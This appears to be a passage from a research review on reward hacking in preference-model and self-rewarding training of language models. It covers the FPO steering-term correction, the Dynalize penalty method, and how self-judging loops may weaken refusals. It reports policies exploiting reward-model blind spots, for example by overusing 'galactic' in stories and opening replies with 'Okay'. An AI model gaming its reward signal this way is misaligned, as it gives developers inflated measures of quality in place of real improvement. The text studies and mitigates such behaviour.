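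Let $\theta$ be the policy's weights, $\phi^*(\theta)$ the reward model's weights after retraining, and $J$ the policy's objective. By the chain rule, the full gradient is

$$\frac{d}{d\theta} J\big(\theta, \phi^*(\theta)\big) = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} + \left( \frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta} \right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}.$$

Standard methods use only the first term and treat the reward model as fixed. The second term, called the steering term, measures how the policy's answers will change the reward model. Gauthier and colleagues argue that ignoring it leads to "alignment collapse", in which the policy exploits the reward model's blind spots and retraining on the resulting answers reinforces the errors.

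Calculating the steering term exactly isn't practical for a large model. Their correction, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), approximates it for each answer as

$$-\big( r_\phi(x,y) - U(x,y) \big)\, \big\| \nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y) \big\|^2,$$

where $U$ is the answer's true value. If the reward model gives 5 to an answer worth 3, and the squared length of the gradient is 0.2, the correction is −0.4. An answer worth 5 that scores only 3 gets a bonus of 0.4.

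This approximation is safer than the full steering term in one respect. The full term favours any answer that would raise the retrained reward model's scores, whether or not the higher scores are deserved. The approximation depends only on an answer's own score, so it always acts against overrating.

The true value is usually unknown, so a second version uses the change in the answer's score between two successive reward models. If retraining lowered the score, the answer was probably overrated.

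Gauthier and colleagues tested both on a small Llama model with 1 billion parameters. This experiment didn't use policy gradients. The policy wrote eight answers to each prompt and trained on the one with the highest score, while a frozen copy of Llama labelled pairs for the reward model. The outcome was a comparison of answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions:

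| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with true preferences, against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2 |
| FPO from score changes, against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6 |

The "true preferences" in the first row came from the frozen Llama model, and standard training didn't use them to select answers, so some of the larger gain may come from this extra information. The second version is a fairer test, and its advantage is small.

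Only part of this analysis applies to self-rewarding training. In both loops, the policy determines which answers receive labels, and each update can change later scores. But Gauthier and colleagues' reward model gets new labels from an outside source, which can correct its mistakes, while a self-judging model has no such source. The self-judging model also uses the same weights to answer and to judge, so training on answers changes the judge directly, without the separate retraining step that the theory assumes.

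The FPO correction is hard to transfer to a self-judging model, because the model has no measure of $U$ and a change in its scores may reflect drift in its judging. This drift can be large. In Meta-Rewarding, the judge's scores for the same answers rose by more than half a point.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) saw exploitation more directly in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, though again with a separate reward model and reinforcement learning. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on creative writing and on clinical counselling. The reward rose throughout, while scores on outside benchmarks peaked and then fell. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", and about 60% of counselling replies began with "Okay".

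The Dynalize method has another language model read a sample of answers every five steps and describe any bad habit that the reward model seems to encourage. A judge then checks each new answer for the listed habits, and each one it finds reduces the reward by 0.5. The list grows by at most one habit at a time, and a habit is removed once it no longer appears in the sampled answers.

| Benchmark | Reward model only, peak | Final | Dynalize, peak | Final |
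|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling (MindEval) | 3.69 | 3.37 | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing (EQ-Bench) | 58.9 | 54.8 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Retraining the reward model on the habits that Dynalize had found didn't prevent exploitation. In a self-rewarding loop, a separate model could look for such habits in the answers between rounds. Having the model check itself would take fewer resources, but it might miss the habits that its judgements had encouraged.

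### Safety over several rounds

The judging prompt is a particular weakness for safety. Meta-Rewarding, Temporal Self-Rewarding and Chen and colleagues' judge baseline all use Yuan and colleagues' five criteria, which don't mention harm. A model that applied them literally would score a detailed answer to a harmful request above a refusal. A model with earlier safety training might still score the refusal higher, but the preference label would then depend on values that later rounds can change.

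Similar answers add to the risk because training on pairs of refusals can make a model refuse less, as Razin and colleagues found. If self-rewarding makes a model's answers more alike, unsafe prompts will produce more of these pairs in later rounds. The size of the effect would depend on how many unsafe prompts are in the training data, and the seed prompts in the self-rewarding experiments are mostly ordinary requests.

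The main benchmarks in these experiments test chat, knowledge, reasoning and coding, so a rising score is little evidence about refusals. The closest result is on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, where Llama 3.1 8B scored 50.5% before the rounds, 51.8% after four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding and 54.4% after two rounds of the temporal version. A model can get better at avoiding misconceptions while becoming more willing to help with harmful requests, so developers would need to measure refusals separately after each round.
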